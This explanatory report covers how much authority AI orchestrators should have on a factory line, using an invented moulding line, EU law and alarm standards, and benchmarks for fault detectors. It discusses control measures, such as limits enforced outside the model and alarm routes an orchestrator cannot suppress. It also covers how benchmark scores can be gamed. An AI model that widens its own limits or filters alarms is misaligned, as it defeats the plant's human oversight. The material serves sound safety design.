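- **Observer:** the software handles everything. The coordinator can read the log and use an emergency off-switch.

The orchestrator fits the "approver" level best, although the coordinator becomes more like an operator once the orchestrator has handed over the pressure peak. The scale also fits factories imperfectly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever first requests the agent's services. On the moulding line, engineers would set up the orchestrator and its limits, and the coordinator would inherit both at the start of a shift.

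Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or safely let a less capable one run a simple task alone. They propose measuring an agent's level by running it without help, then adding approvals, then advice, until it succeeds often enough. The result would partly reflect capability, though, since an agent might fail alone either because its designers made it wait for approval or because it can't do the job.

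*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to help companies sort their agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. The finer division in *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) may be more useful for a factory. It treats the authority to carry out a task as separate from the authority to break it into steps, to start it, and to change how the people and software work together. The same software can have a different level for each task. On the moulding line, the orchestrator may start and carry out a temperature correction, but it should not be able to widen its own 2 °C limit.

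### An authority table for the moulding line

A plant can list permissions for each action instead of assigning the orchestrator a level. The table does this for the invented line. A recipe is the stored machine settings for a product. "Plant, in advance" means that the plant approved that type of action when it set the limits, so individual cases need no approval.

| Action | Detects the need | Proposes | Approves | Acts | Can reverse |
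|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mould temperature within 2 °C | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Plant, in advance | Orchestrator | Orchestrator or coordinator |
| Quarantine parts | Orchestrator or coordinator | Orchestrator or coordinator | Plant, in advance | Orchestrator | Coordinator, after inspection |
| Stop the line | Orchestrator or any worker | Whoever detects the need | Plant, in advance | Whoever detects the need | Coordinator, by restarting |
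| Change the recipe | Orchestrator or coordinator | Orchestrator or coordinator | Coordinator, or a process engineer if the change is permanent | Coordinator | Coordinator, for future parts only |
| Restart after a fault | Coordinator | Coordinator | Coordinator, after checking the machine | Coordinator | Anyone, by stopping the line |
| Bypass an interlock | Maintenance technician | Maintenance technician | Safety manager | Maintenance technician | Technician or safety manager |

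Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* recommends sorting decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty. The time available also matters because it determines whether a person can take part.

A small temperature correction has a mild effect, and the orchestrator can undo it within minutes. If the orchestrator had to wait for approval, the line would keep making housings in a mould that was too cold.

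The software may quarantine housings without asking the coordinator, because it has to act before the next housing arrives 10 seconds later. Quarantine does little harm and can be reversed, since the housings stay intact in the bin. Only the coordinator may release them, because they can wait and a defective housing is hard to recover once it has reached a customer.

Stopping the line reduces production but can prevent much more expensive damage, sometimes within seconds. Toyota's workers also have the authority to stop the line, under jidoka. But a stop can itself do harm. For example, plastic can degrade if left too long in a heated barrel. Manufacturing Today notes that stopping a machine may be harmless during a planned changeover but disastrous during a time-sensitive process. On another line, the plant might therefore let the orchestrator stop only some of the machines.

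A recipe change affects every housing made after it, at a rate of 360 an hour. The coordinator can reload the old settings but can't repair the parts already made with the new ones. The coordinator usually has time to approve a change before it takes effect, because the line can run on the old recipe or stand still in the meantime.

Restarting a machine carries quite different risks from stopping it. Somebody may be reaching in to clear a stuck part, and the orchestrator may have no sensor that would detect them. Waiting only reduces output, so the coordinator checks the machine in person before restarting it.

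Without the guard interlock, the mould could crush a hand before anyone had time to react, and the injury would be irreversible. The orchestrator therefore has no connection that lets it bypass the interlock. A technician may bypass it for maintenance only if the safety manager agrees and other protection is in place.

### The time test

A person can be the safeguard against a fault only if

detection + noticing + diagnosis + action < time to harm.

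Each term is a length of time. "Noticing" includes walking to the machine, and "action" includes the time the process takes to respond.

Suppose molten plastic starts to leak behind the mould and will reach expensive wiring in 90 seconds. Even if the software detects the leak immediately, the coordinator needs 30 seconds to see the alert, a minute to reach the machine, two minutes to find the cause and 30 seconds to stop the machine. That adds up to four minutes, so the plastic reaches the wiring two and a half minutes before the machine stops. Even if better diagnostic software identified the cause in the alert and saved the full two minutes, the coordinator would still be 30 seconds late.

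In this case the machine has to stop automatically, and the coordinator can take over afterwards. The plant could also change the timing, for example with a shield that delays the damage or a remote stop button that saves the coordinator the walk. Detection takes time too, and if the detector waited for six abnormal cycles before flagging the leak, it would use up 60 of the 90 seconds.

The coordinator has time to handle the pressure peak, because the quarantine bin will be full in nine minutes and a response takes about four. But if three such exceptions arrive together and the coordinator deals with them in turn, the third gets an answer after 12 minutes, three minutes too late. A larger burst could become an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

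Plants should therefore run the test with slow responses as well as typical ones. If a coordinator usually responds in four minutes but takes 15 during a lunch break, the line has no safeguard then unless someone else is on call.

### Vetoes, approvals and time-outs

A person can control an automatic action before or after it happens. *Co-creation Design Patterns for Human-AI Teaming in Manufacturing and Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Emmanouilidis, Zotelli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes software that waits for approval, software that warns of an action so that a person can veto it, and software that acts and then informs a person who can cancel the action. If the coordinator doesn't respond, the action goes ahead under the veto model but not under prior approval.

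Suppose the orchestrator proposes 100 actions, of which five are wrong. The coordinator responds in time to 80% of both the right and the wrong ones, and always judges them correctly. If actions go ahead unless the coordinator vetoes them, one wrong action goes ahead. If they need the coordinator's prior approval, 19 correct actions do not happen in time. Prior approval is therefore better only if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed correct one. That could easily be true of a recipe change that ruins hours of production, but not of a temperature correction.

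This calculation assumes that the coordinator examines each proposal. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged approvers may start rubber-stamping, and Manufacturing Today describes an overnight queue that gives staff more recommendations to approve than they can properly read.

An approval request also needs a time-out rule that sets what the software does if nobody answers. For the pressure peak, the orchestrator could keep diverting parts and leave the pressure unchanged, since a missing answer does not count as approval for the 9% reduction. It could call the shift supervisor after five minutes without an answer, and stop the line shortly before the bin is full.

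Software that defaults to a safe state after a time-out puts the process in a condition where it can wait without causing serious harm. Engineers have to define that state for each process, because switching everything off can be dangerous. A chemical reactor that generates its own heat, for instance, may still need its cooling pumps after production stops. The time-out must be short enough to leave time to reach the safe state. If a plant needs three minutes to shut down safely and harm would follow in nine, the software must start the shutdown within six minutes.

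### Limits enforced outside the AI model

A limit such as "never change the holding pressure by more than 3%" is more reliable when it is enforced by separate, conventional software between the language model and the controller. That software rejects any command that is not on the permitted list or is outside its range, and the model has no permission to edit the list. If the limit is only written in the model's instructions, the model might misread it, lose track of it during a long task or calculate the change incorrectly.

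The moulding line's 3% limit is safer because it applies to a fixed reference setting rather than the current one. If it applied to the current setting, six successive 3% cuts would lower the pressure by about 17%, because 0.97⁶ is about 0.83. The limit protects the line only as long as the orchestrator can't change the reference setting.

The right range can also vary by product. Leonor Marques of the software company Critical Manufacturing told Manufacturing Today that decisions need data from the manufacturing execution system, because sensor values alone don't show which product a line is making or how its equipment is set up. The checking software could load a different permitted range with each recipe and block automatic changes if it can't identify the current recipe.

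Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that a new tool or setting would require a renewed certificate. A certificate alone would not block a bad command, but reviewing an agent's authority after a change also makes sense within a plant. If engineers connect the orchestrator to another machine, they should review its whole authority table, because an action that was harmless before may now affect the second machine.

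### Fixed and adaptive allocation

The authority table is a fixed allocation, since the rules for each action stay the same all day. In adaptive allocation, the rules change with conditions. For example, a plant might limit the orchestrator to giving advice for the first half-hour after a mould change, when it has little recent data, and restore its normal permissions once the process is stable.

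One argument for adaptive allocation is that people have limited ability to judge, as events unfold, whether they or the software should decide. Emmanouilidis and colleagues give this as the reason researchers have proposed "sliding autonomy", in which agent software manages changes in who decides. Manufacturing Today recommends expanding the software's authority separately for each type of decision and reducing it automatically when data quality, production conditions or the model's behaviour change. It quotes Rich Campagna of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who says most customers at first let agents only recommend changes to network policy, and may later drop human approval for some types of decision. This is a vendor's account of its customers and includes no figures on how well the approach works.

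A few good weeks may not provide enough evidence to trust the software. In the earlier example of a €10,000 mistake, the software should decide alone only if its chance of error is below 4%. To be about 95% confident of that, the plant would have to audit 74 decisions in a row and find no errors. Fifty would not be enough, because software that errs 5% of the time has an 8% chance of getting 50 in a row right. Even an audit of 74 decisions would not cover unfamiliar faults.

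Adaptive allocation can also overload the coordinator when something goes wrong. Suppose the software settles ten deviations an hour and passes one to the coordinator, who needs four minutes for each. If a failing sensor causes the software to lose its permissions, the coordinator receives all 11, or 44 minutes of work an hour. The coordinator also needs to see at a glance whether they or the software has authority, or both might respond to a deviation, or neither. A cautious compromise is to let the software lose permissions automatically but require a person to restore them.

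Some researchers want people and AI to make decisions together rather than divide them. In what Emmanouilidis and colleagues call joint action, a person develops several candidate decisions with the AI and then selects one. For example, the coordinator might ask the orchestrator to simulate a 4% pressure cut, add a longer cooling time and compare the results. The researchers argue that such a decision no longer belongs to the person or the AI alone, and that a linear scale from manual to automatic cannot represent it. Their manufacturing case covers only the first design phase, a series of workshops between April and June 2024 that produced workflows and early lists of risks. It did not test whether teams made better decisions. Joint action takes time, so it is much better suited to changing a recipe than responding to a leak.

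### Objections to these models

Critics point out that levels describe a division of authority but give no guidance on which division to choose. The National Research Council partly addressed this by proposing that software have less authority over choices whose results are uncertain or risky. In air traffic control, for example, transferring an aircraft to another controller is predictable, but sending an instruction to a pilot is less predictable because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. The authority table uses similar reasoning, and the hand-off rule can quantify the trade-offs in some of the choices.

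The models may also fail to predict how people behave. Replying to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial tasks towards real operating environments. This is a good reason to measure how well a coordinator performs in experiments that compare degrees of automation, rather than infer it from a level. A plant can still use the four functions to specify permissions, because doing so does not depend on a theory of how operators think.

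An older objection, best known from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. In its 1998 report, the council responded that designers should choose what to automate based on people's strengths and weaknesses. People are poor at watching for rare, unexpected events but good at solving problems that require creativity or knowledge from another field.

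This division of work partly follows that advice, because the orchestrator does the monitoring and the coordinator solves the unusual problems. But those problems may be rare and difficult, and the coordinator gets little practice on easier ones. A plant could leave some routine diagnoses to people even if the software could handle them. This takes time and is only worthwhile if the practice helps with hard cases.

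The most serious objection concerns blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced that term for cases in which people blame a human for an automated system's action although the human had limited control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains the comparison in an announcement of a session with Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator.

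The leak on the moulding line shows how this could happen. If the plant relied on the coordinator to stop the machine, the log would record an alert, four minutes without a response, and ruined wiring. A manager reading it might conclude that the coordinator was too slow, although nobody could have arrived in time. Whoever chose a four-minute response as the safeguard against a 90-second fault would be responsible for the failure.

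Elish bases the argument on several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. Such cases can show how blame shifts to an operator, but not how often. An operator can still be at fault under this argument. A coordinator who ignored an alert, for example, had real control if they had nine minutes, clear evidence and a working stop button.

A record of who received the alert is not enough to tell these cases apart. The plant should also record what the screen showed, how much time was left, which actions the coordinator could take and who set the limits. Manufacturing Today recommends that each type of decision have a named business owner who remains responsible even when software does most of the routine work. For the leak, that owner would have to explain why the authority table did not let the orchestrator stop the machine.

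## What standards and law require

EU law dictates some entries in the moulding line's authority table, mainly those that affect people's safety, and engineering standards describe good practice for others. None of these texts treats orchestrators as a category, so which provisions apply depends on what the software does and in which industry. For example, a program that keeps a hand out of a press can face strict rules, but almost none apply to one that adjusts a mould temperature.

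The texts also differ in how binding they are. A plant can ignore a voluntary standard unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. EU regulations bind companies directly. Agency guidance is not compulsory, although inspectors may still judge a plant by it.

### Voluntary standards for alarms

Digital control systems made adding an alarm almost free, and many plants ended up with thousands. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, published an alarm guide, EEMUA 191, after investigators criticised the alarms at a Welsh refinery that exploded in 1994. The International Society of Automation followed with ISA-18.2 (2009, revised in 2016), and the International Electrotechnical Commission with IEC 62682 (2014, revised in 2022). All three are voluntary and mainly serve process industries such as chemicals and refining, but a moulding plant can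 adopt them.

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a sound or visual signal that alerts an operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response. Engineers review each proposed alarm and record its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available to respond. If nobody can name a response, the signal is not an alarm, however unusual the measurement, and belongs in a log. If it were presented as an alarm, it would distract operators, and they would learn that alarms can wait.

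The one-degree temperature correction on the moulding line needs only a log entry. The 9% pressure peak is an alarm because the coordinator has to act before the quarantine bin fills. Most exceptions meet the definition of an alarm, even if they arrive as chat messages or tasks in the production software, so a plant that counts only the alarms on its control display will underestimate the coordinator's load.

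ISA-18.2 treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as likely to be acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. EEMUA 191 rates fewer than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. The 5% false alarm rate that Ayad reported would give the moulding line 18 false alarms an hour, 1.5 times the ISA maximum.

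By the usual threshold, an alarm flood begins when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. It ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. ISA-18.2 recommends that operators spend less than about 1% of their time in floods. This target can be used to find problems that don't show up in the average alarm rate. For example, a plant with 144 alarms a day is within the guideline of six an hour. But if the alarms arrive in 12 bursts of 12, each within its own ten-minute period, the operator is in a flood for 12 of the day's 144 ten-minute periods, or about 8% of the time.

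These figures are based mostly on industry experience with ordinary alarms, many of which an operator can answer quickly. Exceptions take longer because the orchestrator has already handled the easy cases. If each exception took four minutes, 12 an hour would take 48 minutes. A plant should therefore base its limit on how long its own exceptions take.

### A voluntary standard for process safety

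IEC 61511 (2016), the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, covers chemical plants and refineries but not the guards on a moulding machine. It is voluntary, but US rules require plants that handle large quantities of hazardous chemicals to follow generally accepted good engineering practice, and the US workplace safety regulator confirmed in 2000 that an earlier American standard on the same subject counts as an example.

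The standard requires the safety system to be separate from ordinary control unless the company builds the control system to the same safety requirements. If one controller runs both a cooling valve and the emergency shutdown, a single fault can leave the valve shut and prevent the shutdown from working.

Suppose an operator fails to respond to one dangerous event in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails in one in 100. If the two are independent, both fail in one event in 1,000. But if both rely on a temperature sensor that is faulty in one event in 50, both will fail in at least one event in 50, which is at least 20 times as often.

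An orchestrator belongs on the ordinary control side of this divide. It may read data from the safety system but should not be able to change that system. Safety engineers also have to treat the orchestrator as a possible cause of accidents, since it can send a bad set point.

When engineers calculate whether a plant has enough protection, they can count an operator's response to an alarm. If the alarm comes through the ordinary control system, IEC 61511 lets them assume that the response reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. Suppose a reactor overheats once every ten years and the company wants no more than one accident in 10,000 years. The operator's response brings the expected rate down to one in 100 years, so the safety instrumented system must reduce it by another factor of 100. Engineers normally count the response only if the alarm is clear, the response is written down and practised,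 and the case passes the time test.

Better diagnosis from an orchestrator might help the operator respond, but it does not raise the cap. An alarm gets no credit if the orchestrator can both cause the event and suppress the alarm. A credited alarm should therefore reach the operator through a route that the orchestrator can't filter or delay. The factor of ten is a planning assumption, and nobody has to measure whether a particular coordinator on a night shift achieves it.

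### When the EU AI Act applies to factory software

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding, but its human oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Factory software can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and several ways of managing workers.

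The table applies these tests to some possible uses.

| What the software does | High-risk? | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects mould temperature, quarantines housings or reschedules orders | No, if a failure would not endanger anyone | Not applicable |
| Detects a hand in the mould and stops it from closing | Yes, if an outside body must assess it | Not yet fixed, because machinery now follows a separate route |
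| Keeps pressure in a public gas network within safe limits | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Sends each exception to the coordinator who has answered fastest in the past | Probably, because it allocates work by individual behaviour | 2 December 2027 |

A quality or scheduling orchestrator is therefore usually outside the high-risk class, but a plant could easily bring it into that class, as the last row shows. The Act's list covers software that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. An orchestrator that sends every exception to whoever is on shift does neither. If engineers later add a feature that ranks coordinators by response time, the supplier and the plant could take on many legal duties.

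The original Act counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property, which might include an orchestrator whose mistake could start a fire. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports in its August 2026 *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* that the amendments clarify which systems are high-risk and what counts as a safety component, so a plant with a borderline case such as this one should use the amended text.

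The European Commission was also consulting on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems. According to the Arnold & Porter digest for October, the trade association MedTech Europe responded that medical devices combining rule-based and AI functions could face legal uncertainty. Factories could face the same uncertainty, since a well-designed orchestrator often uses conventional software to enforce fixed limits on a language model.

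The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I. As of December 2026, no factory has to comply with the oversight duties described below.

### The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26

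Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies in its behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
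- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the plant, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The plant must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work.

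A coordinator who could see that a recommendation was wrong but needed a manager's permission to reject it would not have the authority that Article 26 requires. The words "necessary support" could also help a coordinator who receives more exceptions than one person can examine, although the Act sets no maximum workload.

The duty on automation bias is harder to enforce. Article 14 requires a design that enables people to stay aware of the bias, but people who are aware of it can still miss errors. A provider might add a warning to the screen and a chapter to the training course. An inspector can check that both exist, but neither shows how many wrong diagnoses coordinators will accept. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that coordinators must catch, and experiments with operators are needed to test whether such warnings change what people do.

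### A separate route for machinery

Many of the strictest rules for factories come from machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, including their software. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006.

An outside body has to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. The control system of such a machine must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space. The system must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer or user keeps for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

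According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The aim was to spare manufacturers from assessing an AI safety component under one law and then the whole machine under another. The AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

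Until then, a vision system that stops a press when it detects a hand must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements but is not subject to any specific rule on automation bias. EUROGIP notes that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, and that the effect of the change will depend on what the delegated act contains.

The duties of the plant that uses the machine are less certain. Articles 2 and 3 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 require the Commission to add health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which covers the design and construction of machines. Article 26 of the AI Act covers the people who oversee the system after installation, and its duties do not fit easily into a list of design requirements. Other EU law does already require employers to train workers to use equipment safely.

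The orchestrator on the moulding line performs no safety function, because the guard interlock works without it. Adding it to an existing machine could still be a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation, which means a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects. Software that can restart the machine by itself might qualify, but software that corrects a temperature is unlikely to.

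### Medicines: the draft Annex 22

Medicine manufacturers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors judge compliance against a detailed official guide. *Annex 22* would add rules for AI to this guide. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, released it for consultation in July 2025. The annex covers models used in what it calls critical applications, those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

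In critical applications, the draft allows only models that are static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). It therefore excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications. This is probably because manufacturers test a model before they use it, and the results are weak evidence of how it will perform if it has since changed or if its output can vary for the same input.

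Under the draft, a plant that fills vials could use a camera system with fixed parameters to reject cracked glass, but it could not let a language model decide whether a temperature deviation had spoiled a batch. A language model could help write a cleaning schedule if this had no direct effect on the product, and a qualified person would be responsible for checking that the output was suitable. The language-model agents that Vyas and Mercangöz built to diagnose faults could not make critical decisions on such a line.

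Several provisions resemble the hand-off rules of an orchestrator. If a model has very low confidence, the manufacturer should consider having it mark a case "undecided" instead of guessing. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the plant has to know how well its people do the job now. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials. To be 95% confident that the camera catches more than 90%, a test on 29 cracked vials would be enough if the camera caught all of them. Under the draft, each subgroup also needs enough test data, so cracks and loose stoppers would each need their own sample.

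When a model only advises a person, PIC/S lets the manufacturer test the model less, but the manufacturer must then describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would in any manual process, and keep records. Critical uses may require a person to check every output. PIC/S goes further than Article 14 by treating the reviewer's performance as something to measure.

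Even careful review of every output can miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that rated the risk of production deviations. The quality team approved each rating. At a packaging site, the tool never gave a rating above medium, because the developers had trained it on data from a sterile manufacturing site and it was looking for words such as "sterile". Some of the deviations should have been rated high-risk, but each rating looked plausible by itself. The client found the error only when it compared several months of ratings by site. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it shows why a signature on every output is weak evidence that review works.

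Annex 22 was still a draft when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's column on 4 November 2026. In meeting notes from February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected a final version by the end of the year. Industry associations at the meeting asked for language models to be allowed in critical applications with suitable safeguards. Until the new annex takes effect, manufacturers work under Annex 11, the general rules for computerised systems, which were last substantively updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

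The ban on language models may not last. The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on safeguards that might make them acceptable. It asked experts what form of human oversight a plant still needs once it has safeguards, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy and accountability. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models whatever the safeguards and oversight. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* announcement lists these questions. The regulators who drafted the human-review provisions are evidently unsure whether they are effective.

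### Guidance on AI in industrial control

The broadest guidance on this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with eight partner agencies in seven countries, including the US. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and written for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. A maker of plastic housings would usually fall outside that audience but could still use the advice.

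CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also concludes that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial settings. According to CISA, plants typically use predictive models near the equipment and language models in business systems. A language-model orchestrator that sends set points to a machine would go beyond that practice.

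The recommended network design also makes limited autonomy harder to implement. CISA prefers plants to push data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network, which an attacker could exploit. An orchestrator that only advises can work this way, but one that corrects a mould temperature needs a route for its commands, and the plant would have to protect that route and restrict what passes through it.

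Owners should also set thresholds at which the process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and log AI decisions under an identity separate from any person's. They should compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults, but CISA sets no numerical limit on false alarms. In its worked example, an invented project to predict generator failures, the target is 25% less downtime, and erroneous alarms need only be "rare".

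The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. The guidance does not specify how often staff should practise or what standard they should reach.

CISA also says that keeping people in the loop helps maintain their training, but it cites no study to support this. Any benefit probably depends on whether people diagnose faults themselves or only approve the software's explanations.

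## Tests of the software without people

Developers can test much of an orchestrator without a factory or a coordinator. They feed it recorded measurements or connect it to a simulated plant, then compare its output with known faults.

A recording can show whether a detector notices a fault, how soon it does so and how often it raises a false alarm. Developers can't use it to test whether a response works, because the recorded readings stay the same whatever the software does. If the orchestrator lowers the holding pressure, the next recorded curve still shows the old pressure. A simulator calculates the effect of each action, so developers can also test responses, and can repeat faults that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant. The reliability of the results depends on how accurately the simulator models the plant.

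### Three benchmarks for detectors

Chemical engineers have compared fault detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, since the 1990s. The plant has a reactor and four other main units, and turns four reactants into two products and a by-product. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes a dataset that covers fault-free runs and 20 simulated faults, such as a sticking cooling valve, with readings every three minutes.

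*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) tests a neural network that learns which measurements affect each other. The network's average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) over all 20 faults is 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Most studies leave out faults 3, 9 and 15, which researchers widely regard as undetectable. If the network scored 0.5 on those three, leaving them out would raise its average to 0.82.

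Studies also use different measures. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) gives F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.82 for several methods on the same process. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, the share of true anomalies that the detector flags. Comparing an F1 of 0.82 with an AUROC of 0.77 doesn't show which detector is better.

The simulated plant can also change its product mix, for example from equal amounts of the two products to a ratio of 90 to 10. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) tests a diagnosis model on a mode of operation it was not trained on. Without adaptation, the model averaged 79 out of 100 across six modes, with scores ranging from 67 to 89. A factory that often switches products should therefore ask for results on each product, since a weak result on one may not show in the average.

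SWaT, a common source of recorded sensor data, comes from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers built for security experiments and deliberately attacked. On this data, the agent system from Yu and colleagues, which designs its own detectors, reached an AUROC of 0.84 and an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds, of 0.68. A rival agent system scored 0.58 and 0.08. The comparison is weak, however, because it was mostly with other agent systems rather than with detectors that specialists had built for the task.

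The best-known image benchmark is MVTec AD, with 5,354 photographs of 15 products and surfaces, such as screws, pills and leather. *Multi-AD* (2026) reports 73 types of defect in the photographs. Detectors train on 3,629 images of defect-free items, according to *MambaADv2* (2026), and are tested on the other 1,725.

Yu and colleagues' system scored 0.87 on AUROC and 0.97 on AUPRC on the benchmark's metal nuts. The AUPRC is less impressive than it looks because guessing would also score high on this test. When the researchers removed the agent that gathers background knowledge, AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance, but AUPRC was still 0.81. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the test, so about 81% of the metal-nut images must show defects. On the moulding line, where 0.1% of housings are defective, guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.001.

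Detectors can also get worse at inspecting old products as they learn new ones. *Exploring Multimodal Prompts For Unsupervised Continuous Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes a test of two older methods that learn the MVTec products one after another. By the end, their average AUROC was only 0.62 and 0.54. Both scored above 0.98 on zippers, the last product, but one scored 0.13 on bottles, the first, which means it usually gave good bottles higher anomaly scores than defective ones. A plant that retrains a camera system for a new product should retest it on the old ones.

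### How one lucky hit can count as a whole fault

Faults in sensor data usually last for many readings. For years, researchers commonly scored detectors with a rule called point adjustment, which credits the software with detecting every reading in a fault if it flags any one of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains that researchers originally adopted the rule because a human operator who received one alarm could examine the surrounding data and find the whole fault.

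Suppose a recording from the moulding line covers 1,000 cycles, including one fault that lasts 100 cycles. Detector A flags 5% of cycles at random. Detector B uses the pressure curves and catches most of the fault, with some false alarms. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2H/(H + F + N),

where H is the number of fault cycles flagged, F is the number of false alarms and N is the number of fault cycles. Point adjustment replaces H with the full length of every fault that contains at least one flag.

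| | A: random flags | B: reads the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Fault cycles flagged | 5 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Normal cycles flagged | 45 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| F1 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| F1 after point adjustment | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The random detector gets the best score after adjustment. It has a 99.4% chance of hitting a 100-cycle fault at least once, and one hit counts as detecting all 100 cycles. Siwon Kim and colleagues demonstrated this problem on real benchmarks in 2022. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) recounts that random scores got the highest adjusted F1 on most datasets and the lowest F1 without adjustment.

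Point adjustment also ignores delay. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives examples in which a detector gets full recall whether its alarm comes early or late in the fault. The fault on the moulding line lasts almost 17 minutes, so an alarm on the last cycle would come well after the quarantine bin had filled.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* describes several fixes. One calculates precision before the adjustment, which cuts detector A's score to 0.18 and leaves B with 0.70. Another gives credit only if the software flags a minimum share of the fault, and a third gives credit only if the software raises the alarm within the first few readings.

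*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors can still do well on the newer measures. In a single run, they rarely could. On measures based on precision and recall, a random detector came within 10% of the best real one on at most 2% of the recordings. But researchers can run a detector many times and publish only the best result. On measures based on the ROC curve, nine to 11 random attempts were enough to come that close on a quarter of recordings. Measures based on precision and recall remained reliable on nearly every benchmark. A plant comparing suppliers should therefore ask for precision and recall without point adjustment, and for the number of runs behind each figure.

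### Language models that diagnose faults

In many orchestrators, a language model reads the output of a conventional diagnostic tool and makes the final judgement. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested this arrangement with seven recent models on 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman process. Each model had to choose among six diagnoses.

| Who makes the diagnosis | Correct |
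|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model that also sees the tool's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Tool alone | 83.3% |

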